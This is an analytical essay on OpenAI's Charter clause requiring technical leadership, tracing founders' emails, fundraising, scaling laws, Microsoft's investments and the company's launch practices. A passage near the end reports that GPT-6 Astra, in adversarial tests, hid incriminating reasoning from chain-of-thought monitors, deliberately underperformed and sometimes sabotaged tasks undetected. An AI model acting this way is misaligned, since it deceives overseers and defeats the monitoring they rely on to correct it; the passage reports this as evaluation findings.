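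The presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes a plan involving the United States, China and Russia, citing The Atlantic. In Long Yue's summary, Brockman and Sutskever devised the plan together and imagined an auction. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights and use the money to build it.

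OpenAI disputes part of this. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. If the reported reasoning is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the leadership clause, because a company that expects governments to take over its technology cannot also expect to have much control over AGI's effects just because it built the first system.

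Amodei, a senior figure at OpenAI, thought the organisation's plan was immoral and considered resigning. In December 2017, a few months before the Charter, he warned Brockman, Sutskever and other executives by email that the plan would make an arms race worse.

### 31 January 2018

The exchange closest to the leadership clause in date and wording began when Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then running AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart counting papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure. Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders within the hour and told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

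Brockman replied that night, objecting to the measure because OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He proposed counting major demonstrations of working systems instead. By that count there had been two in five years, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI. Because they used different measures, Musk and Brockman could disagree about whether OpenAI was near the front.

They agreed that OpenAI had to grow. Brockman wanted custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team within three years. He also wanted the staff to grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. But he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and give governments policy advice they could trust. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that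 OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

Brockman refused to be reckless in the final stage, but he saw no conflict between that and expanding as fast as possible beforehand. The Charter has the same gap. He also wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", a phrase that reappears almost unchanged in the Charter.

Brockman also believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he had been right, that would have been a strong reason to want OpenAI to lead. But nobody had solved the problem by early 2021, and it remains unsolved.

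When Musk asked Karpathy for advice, Karpathy replied that "working at the cutting edge of AI is unfortunately expensive." He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding compute, and said they might since have doubled. Google's parent company could easily afford that from its annual profits of about $20 billion, he wrote, while OpenAI was burning cash. He strongly suspected that compute would be necessary to reach AGI and might even be sufficient.

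He then made an argument about openness that is better than anything in the Charter. Others can copy a published algorithm almost at once, and the company with the most compute benefits most. On this view, a laboratory that cannot seriously compete but keeps publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because it does free research for the leader, so a second-rate OpenAI would strengthen Google.

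The argument is sound but incomplete, because catching up is only one way to avoid the harm. OpenAI could also have stopped publishing research that made AI more capable and continued its safety work using models some way behind the best. Karpathy did not discuss that option, or whether a laboratory could influence governments without large models. OpenAI claims to answer the second question in the leadership clause.

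He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for research with the profits from self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, saying that Tesla was the only path with any chance of rivalling Google, and that the chance was small. He left the board in February. By OpenAI's account, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. The people who stayed agreed that someone had to match Google, but they thought OpenAI could do it on its own.

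### The draft of 2 April

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk the full text of the Charter, said that OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. Neither mentioned the sentence on technical leadership. Musk was no longer a director and may have read the draft quickly, so his reply shows little more than that he did not object.

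OpenAI was looking for investors at the time. Eight days earlier, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, whose returns would be capped at 50 times their money. This idea led to the capped-profit company of 2019. The leadership clause may have given OpenAI a reason to raise the money, or it may have stated as a principle a need for money that OpenAI had already decided to meet. The compute emails make the second more likely, because Sutskever had been asking for large amounts of capital since the previous July.

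The text changed little between the draft and the version OpenAI has on its website.

| Passage | Draft of 2 April 2018 | Published Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable "creative work" | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable "work" |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will act "assiduously" to minimise them | OpenAI will act "diligently" to minimise them |
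| Introduction | None in the email | A short paragraph on two years of refining the strategy and the uncertain timeline to AGI |
| Technical leadership | Must be on the cutting edge | The same words |

OpenAI removed "creative" from the definition within days, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) already quoted the shorter version on 10 April. OpenAI had made the other changes by March 2019, after which Willison found no more.

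Of these edits, only the one to the definition changed the meaning much. Without "creative", AGI has to beat people at routine and physical work too, which probably makes it harder to achieve. The edit also acquired legal weight, as Field and Lopatto (2026) report that OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI in almost the same words, again without "creative".

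### Who wrote it

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave the fullest account of the drafting in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which they discuss on *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They report that Amodei has said he started drafting a charter in early 2018 and discussed it for weeks with Altman and Brockman. He had come to see OpenAI's plans as a series of schemes to raise money, and wanted a clear statement of what it would and would not do. In those conversations he argued for the stop-and-assist clause, which he later accused Altman of undermining.

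Hagey and Jin's article, as published by To Vima, supports the view that Amodei did much of the work on the Charter. They report that he was annoyed when Brockman discussed it on a podcast despite having contributed less to it, which suggests that Brockman did contribute something. The claim that Amodei drafted the Charter comes from Amodei himself, who now runs OpenAI's main rival.

None of these accounts identifies who wrote the leadership sentence. Amodei is a plausible candidate, since he was drafting the document and had argued in 2017 that scale produces intelligence. But Sutskever had demanded the best results each year, and Brockman had called for a major expansion. Karpathy's phrase "the cutting edge of AI" had reached both of them two months before the draft, though it is too common to prove anything.

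The trial of Musk's lawsuit, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, brought out more documents but did not settle how the clause was written. The Verge's list of the main findings from the exhibits includes that Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission. That appears to mean the founding statement of December 2015, which did not require OpenAI to lead. Musk wrote an opening section for it. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Brockman, when questioned about the Charter, testified that its stated mission was "still accurate". The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). The compiled emails contain only one draft of the Charter, the version Altman sent on 2 April.

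Those emails show where the first half of the leadership sentence came from. The founders feared Google, came to believe that compute drives progress, and concluded that they needed far more of it. The emails contain almost nothing about the second half, the claim that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Altman offered to support regulation in 2015 and Brockman wanted to advise governments in 2018, but neither considered what an organisation could achieve through such work alone.

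## From technical leadership to outside capital

OpenAI's founders had privately discussed their need for hardware, and on 16 May 2018, about five weeks after publishing the Charter, the company made part of the case publicly. Its *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

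Figures like these are the basis of an argument that a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier needs outside investors. It must build ever larger models, which need more compute. The compute soon costs more than donors will give, and investors who pay for it expect products and returns.

The growth in compute was largely a growth in spending. Better chips contributed, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers repeatedly finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It also chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the figures show how much compute ambitious laboratories used rather than how much progress required. An appendix lists important results that needed little compute, including the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind OpenAI's GPT models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. (A petaflop/s-day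 is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations per second.) A neural translation system in the same post took about 79 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times as much.

Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is about 3,000-fold over five years, compared with about 200,000-fold at the rate OpenAI found in 2018. Even at the slower rate, a laboratory whose largest training run stayed the same size for two years would end up with a twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute.

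In May 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. A few rich donors could have paid for that. OpenAI needed billions only if spending on these runs kept growing at the same rate and it intended to keep up.

### OpenAI LP and Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI acted on that expectation on 11 March 2019, when Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems combined new algorithms with the most compute, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It would have to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much money and still serve its mission.

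Brockman and Sutskever used the Charter to limit what investors could demand, not to explain why OpenAI needed them. They wrote that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Brockman and Sutskever also repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, with no payout to investors if necessary. Their case for capital follows the reasoning of the Charter's leadership clause, though they did not quote it. Because the obligation covered the whole Charter, investors also accepted that clause's requirement that OpenAI be on the cutting edge, which they presumably had little reason to oppose.

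OpenAI set a generous cap on its first investors' returns, at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI expected to set a lower cap for later investors.

At that point it had about 100 employees and nothing to sell. It said it could do the most good by working exclusively on new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to make a return. OpenAI changed this position about four months later, in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that it would license some of its technology "to fund our efforts to build AGI", but not if doing so went against the mission.

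Microsoft had a particular advantage as an investor because it could also supply OpenAI with cheap computing. Fortune explained that OpenAI's corporate competitors often belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, and so did not pay market rates for computing. OpenAI paid market rates unless a supplier gave it a discount. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include terms from September 2016 under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of compute for $10 million. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft offered the early arrangement as a loss leader, hoping for a marketing benefit.

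According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), Nadella said that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to commercialise that technology alongside OpenAI, the right to place 20 employees at OpenAI, and a say in major decisions that affected commercialisation. The 2025 restructuring extended Microsoft's rights beyond the arrival of AGI. It also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns so that OpenAI could raise more capital, although OpenAI had presented the cap in 2019 as a way to raise capital without giving up the mission.

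Even in 2019, Vanian's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* called $1 billion "merely petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need.

### What ten times more compute buys

Microsoft invested before OpenAI had published much evidence that scaling would keep working. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI had promised far more powerful systems if it got more data and computing power, and that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. Microsoft therefore had a reason to take the risk even if it did not believe everything OpenAI told it.

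Better evidence came in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nearly all of them worked at OpenAI, and Amodei guided the project. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. With compute divided in the best way between a larger model and more data, the loss followed a power law:

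**L = (C₀ / C)^0.05**

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days, and *C₀* is a constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. The table applies the formula to four budgets. A loss of 2.66 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Equally likely tokens | Best model size | Data needed |
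|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 | 5.4 times larger | 1.9 times more |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 | 29 times larger | 3.5 times more |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 | 155 times larger | 6.5 times more |

By this formula, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that with such small exponents, large increases in compute bring modest improvements. It also treats scaling laws as fits to the measured range, and the last two rows of the table extrapolate beyond the models Kaplan and colleagues trained.

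These returns were unusually predictable, even if they look poor. A laboratory could estimate how much a given budget would improve its next model, which is useful to tell an investor. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do, so OpenAI had to build one to find out.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. With 175 billion parameters, it was more than 100 times larger than the largest model in the scaling study. It could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. To many people in the field, this seemed to vindicate OpenAI's bet on scale.

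Later work supported the bet on more compute but found that developers had been using it inefficiently. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from Google's DeepMind, tested this with more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, so a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times more data. As a test, the paper introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it on a large range of tasks. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3.

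### The Charter inside OpenAI

While OpenAI was raising this money, it held its staff to the Charter. Karen Hao spent three days at its office for an article that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. She found that the company tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), which quotes her findings, adds that such a text can be twisted to fit a new story, in OpenAI's case the need for revenue.

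Hao's finding shows that the Charter mattered inside OpenAI, but not which parts of it did. An engineer can work towards the leadership clause every day by making models more capable, while the stop-and-assist clause requires no action until a suitable rival comes close to AGI. A company that rewards people for following both will therefore mostly reward work on the first, whatever its leaders intend. Hao also reported a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it operated in private, and described a company obsessed with secrecy and its image, though she did not dismiss its humanitarian mission.

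### The letter of 15 May 2025

OpenAI's clearest later use of the leadership clause is in a letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets from its planned restructuring. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which two outside lawyers signed, defends a financial decision by quoting the Charter's statement that "OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

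The lawyers ended the quotation at the dash and left out the rest of the sentence, that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. That clause is the only part of the Charter that resembles a reason for the duty to lead. They also left out the warning about a competitive race and the promise to stop competing with a safer project, which limits that duty. Bonta could look up the full text, since a footnote gives its address.

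They also placed the quotation in a passage about OpenAI's founding, although the clause dates from 2018.

The most important change is to the mission. The lawyers first quoted it correctly, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but later in the letter they called it OpenAI's mission "to build AGI that benefits all of humanity". If the mission is to build AGI, OpenAI has to be at the frontier by definition, and nobody needs to show that being there gives it influence. Building AGI was only a means to the mission in the Charter and in the 2019 Brockman interview that Not For Private Gain quotes.

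The lawyers then wrote that by 2018 the cost of compute threatened OpenAI's ability to pursue its mission, and that better-funded companies "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI" would overtake it unless it raised more capital. OpenAI had therefore created the capped-profit company and sought partners such as Microsoft to stay "in the vanguard of AI capabilities". By 2025 the problem had grown. Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The lawyers listed what rivals were raising or spending: more than $12 billion at Musk's company xAI, as much as $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google.

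This fairly explains why OpenAI needed investors to remain a leading developer. To connect that need with the public interest, the lawyers relied on the claim that OpenAI would build AGI better than its rivals. They supported this claim by describing the rivals as companies without a charitable mission. Their list of competitors omits Anthropic, which also presents itself as safety-focused and would have been the hardest to fit into the argument.

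The letter's figure for the cost of GPT-3 is doubtful. The lawyers wrote that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times the compute of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and that the cost of developing it ran "into the billions of dollars". The growth in compute was real, but Microsoft, by far OpenAI's largest backer, had invested $1 billion by the time GPT-3 came out, so OpenAI could hardly have spent billions on one model.

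### Whether donations could have paid for it

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's leaders made the same case under oath. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman called a for-profit structure the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. Altman testified that Musk had stopped donating $5 million a quarter, and that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, when the mission needed hundreds of millions and then billions. Sutskever was a little less categorical, saying that seeking donations had met with "reasonable success" but that becoming a for-profit was the consensus way forward, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

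Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was referring to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, which reflects how well the investment turned out, not what OpenAI needed in 2019. The money OpenAI took is a better comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, so the first two investments together equal Molo's figure for Stanford.

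That makes Molo's point stronger than Altman's answer suggests, but it doesn't make it right. Stanford has generations of wealthy graduates, while OpenAI was a young laboratory with an uncertain research programme and had raised about a sixtieth as much. Musk, who now says OpenAI should have stayed a charity, told its leaders in 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. Donations might conceivably have paid for GPT-3, but they would almost certainly not have covered what came after 2021.

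The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether the need for capital justified the for-profit company.

### Whether scale was a choice

All this testimony rests on the assumption that OpenAI had to build very large models, but Hao argues that scaling up was OpenAI's choice, not a technical necessity.

Some of the technical evidence supports her view. The Transformer came from a small experiment, and Chinchilla showed how much developers could gain by changing the training recipe without adding compute. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually measure scaling laws while keeping the network design and training data fixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that the exact shape of a Transformer hardly mattered, but they could not rule out a quite different method that needs much less compute. By 2019, nobody at OpenAI had shown that such a method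 was impossible.

OpenAI's best answer is that a cheaper method would not have helped it for long. Google could adopt any published idea and run it on more hardware, as Karpathy had warned in 2018, and Chinchilla, a better training method, came from a laboratory that also had the compute. If OpenAI aimed to beat or match Google, it probably did need billions, and there is no sign that it overlooked a cheaper route. But Hao is right about the aim itself. OpenAI could have chosen to stay close enough to the best models to study them, which would have cost far less and might have left it less dependent on Microsoft.

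When OpenAI published its compute analysis, it could have matched the largest training runs in the world with hardware costing a few million dollars. Two years later, OpenAI's own GPT-3 was one of the models others had to match, and keeping up cost everyone more, including OpenAI.

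## From technical leadership to rapid product launches

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened a private test of its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3, fifteen months after setting such products aside. The API, or interface, let other companies' software send text to the model and get a reply.

The leadership clause did not require this, since a laboratory can build a very capable model and keep it in-house, as Anthropic did with the first Claude. To get from capability to a launch, OpenAI needed further reasons, and over the years it has given three:

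- **Revenue.** Sales help pay for the next model.
- **Data from use.** Customers find faults and misuses that the laboratory would not have thought of.
- **Exposure.** The public and governments get used to each level of capability before the next one arrives.

The revenue argument follows most directly from the clause, since revenue buys the compute that keeps OpenAI near the front. The exposure argument hardly depends on the clause, because people could get used to AI through any company's products. The three arguments also support different launch speeds, so a company that accepts all of them can justify almost any launch date. Launching early and widely brings in revenue sooner, but people adjust better to small steps with long gaps between them. Learning from use requires many users, but also time to study what they do.

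At first, sales covered only about a twentieth of OpenAI's spending. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports from internal documents that OpenAI expected just under $30 million of revenue and about $545 million of expenses in 2022. Investors covered most of the difference. Products may therefore have helped OpenAI more by attracting investors than by earning money, although OpenAI said it was a coincidence that ChatGPT launched during a fundraising round.

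### Iterative deployment as a loop

OpenAI calls its release strategy iterative deployment. In outline, the company:

1. releases a system that is useful but too weak to do great harm;
2. observes what people do with it and what goes wrong;
3. corrects the model, its safeguards or the rules for using it;
4. releases a stronger system and starts again.

Altman made the case for this in OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. He also thought nobody could plan the transition in advance, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He preferred "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

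OpenAI's experience with the API supports his point about predictions. About two years after opening the API, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 to itself, it might have gone on preparing for the wrong problems.

The loop works only if the gap between releases is longer than the time a harm takes to appear plus the time OpenAI needs to correct it. Some harms appear late. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

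Other harms are permanent. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and planned to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, and from then on nobody could restrict the model's use. When OpenAI sells access through an API, it can cut off a customer or withdraw a model, but rivals will still know that such a model is possible.

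The loop also breaks down if competitors set its speed, because a company that launches because a rival is about to may not have finished correcting the last set of faults. Altman partly allowed for this in the 2023 essay, where he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits, but didn't explain how anyone would recognise that point.

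### GPT-2 and the GPT-3 API

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defends this decision by quoting the Charter's sentence that OpenAI expects to publish less for safety and security reasons, but does not mention the leadership clause.

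OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the meantime the company monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave four outside research groups access to the larger models. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but they had little technical understanding and showed no sign of a workable plan. The company could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who are harder to observe. In its August update, *GPT-2*, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the third version could still change its plan for the full model.

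Withholding GPT-2 offered limited protection because OpenAI had already described it. Students at two universities independently replicated the model. One student decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model.

In April 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He is right that the feared flood of fake text did not follow in 2019. But OpenAI learned this by releasing smaller versions first and watching how they were used, so the harmless result doesn't mean the caution was a mistake. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, had objected to a similar earlier description of GPT-2 by the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the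 staged release already was iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated it given what people knew at the time.

The disagreement affects how fast OpenAI should launch other models. If OpenAI was too careful with GPT-2, it should release models sooner. If Brundage is right, it should follow the example of GPT-2 and allow several months for each step.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model. OpenAI (2020) explained that this would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and would let small companies use a model that was too expensive for them to run. It also made misuse easier to stop, since OpenAI reviewed each application before launch and could cut off a customer later. This addressed the problem of irreversible releases much better than the staged release of GPT-2, which ended with anyone able to download the full model. Brockman and two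 colleagues also came close to the reasoning of the leadership clause when they wrote that OpenAI cared most about AGI benefiting everyone, and that commercial products were one way to secure "enough funding to succeed".

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people inside the company have said that fear of competitors decided the date. Kevin Roose reported on the launch in a February 2023 New York Times column, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces in full. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out, but in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. Some executives worried that a rival would release one first, and thought that releasing something with an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new model. Thirteen days after that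 order, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3.

The rival was Anthropic, according to a Reuters article that Inside Retail republished in June 2026. Four people familiar with the matter said that Altman had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot and ordered staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI officials had earlier considered a launch in March 2023. The rumours hurried OpenAI even though Anthropic had chosen not to release its chatbot, Claude, at that point.

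Brockman gave Kahn a less dramatic account. OpenAI had started building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve its language models through constant human feedback. Test users didn't know what to talk to it about, and an attempt to build expert chatbots for particular professions failed, partly for lack of data, so OpenAI released the general chatbot to the public almost as a last resort.

These accounts are compatible. Brockman's explains why OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot, and the anonymous ones explain why the company released it that fortnight. Roose's sources spoke within about two months of the launch, before the rivalry with Anthropic became a public feud. OpenAI declined to comment for Roose's column.

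OpenAI did not rush its strongest model, GPT-4, which had already been through months of testing by November 2022 and was released in March 2023, roughly as planned. ChatGPT used a weaker and better-understood model, so rushing it was less dangerous than rushing GPT-4 would have been. OpenAI's most influential launch therefore owed little to making its most capable model public, which the company did not do for another three and a half months.

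Roose's headline said ChatGPT had started an "A.I. Arms Race". Later that month, Altman published his essay on gradual release. He did not discuss whether ChatGPT had brought the industry closer to the unsafe race that would make OpenAI change its plans.

### Evidence of shortened testing

On 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a faster model that handled speech and images as well as text. Two months later the Washington Post reported, in an article that Sun Journal republished, that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* adds that the company fitted the tests into a week, and that a member of its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic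 risks, described the timing as "squeezed".

Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, conceded that the launch had been stressful but insisted that the company had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. It also reports that the preparedness team member agreed that the company had met its obligations. Both sides therefore accept that the schedule was tight, but disagree about whether the tests were good enough. Planning a party early suggests that managers expected the model to pass, but doesn't prove that they would have launched it if it had failed.

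In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a broader change. City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, says testers now had days to assess a new model, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM linked this to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless" and, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, said the company wants the technology out faster because more people want it. Competition and demand overlap as explanations, since customers who can't get a new model from OpenAI can buy one elsewhere.

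OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had sped up its evaluations. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. The comparison with GPT-4 is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-4 was a new generation and many of the models that followed were smaller advances that needed less work. Still, neither automation nor smaller advances would explain the testers' complaint that the tests had become less thorough.

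Iterative deployment may have made short tests easier to accept, because a company that expects to find faults after a launch has less reason to look for all of them beforehand. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this approach in 2023: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi but argues that companies should keep products in the laboratory until they have fully tested them. Mehdi's argument is convincing for awkward answers and confusing features, which a company can fix once users complain. It is much weaker for products that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, because the first serious case may be a disaster.

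Competition changed OpenAI's plans again in December 2025. About two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports of the memo, he told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. The memo is good evidence that a rival could change OpenAI's priorities within days, but not that anyone cut a safety test.

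### The GPT-6 releases

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. It published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) 11 weeks later on 9 July, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 8 weeks after that, on 3 September. In 2019, OpenAI left about three months between releases of different sizes of GPT-2, which is longer than either gap between these flagship models. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about five more models in the time it takes researchers to complete a year-long study of a harm.

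However, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

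OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race. The delay is the best evidence that rivals alone don't decide when OpenAI launches, but it lasted only weeks, and OpenAI released the model with a serious problem unsolved.

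That problem affects the observation step of the loop. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But the company will learn less from each release if its models get better at hiding what they are doing.

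OpenAI kept correcting its account of Astra after the launch. On 9 September it added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, and added information on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later, less than four weeks after the launch, it added dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI had therefore moved on to having the model act continuously while it was still revising the safety evidence for the original release.

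The system card also says that OpenAI's experience using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for the public version. Evidently, OpenAI can learn some of what it expects to learn from deployment before the public has access.

### Leadership, learning or demand

The table applies the three-way test to six occasions when OpenAI or its leaders explained a launch or their approach to launches. Learning, revenue for its own sake, access and demand count as other reasons.

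| Statement | Cites the leadership clause | Uses its reasoning | Appeals to learning | Appeals to revenue, access or demand |
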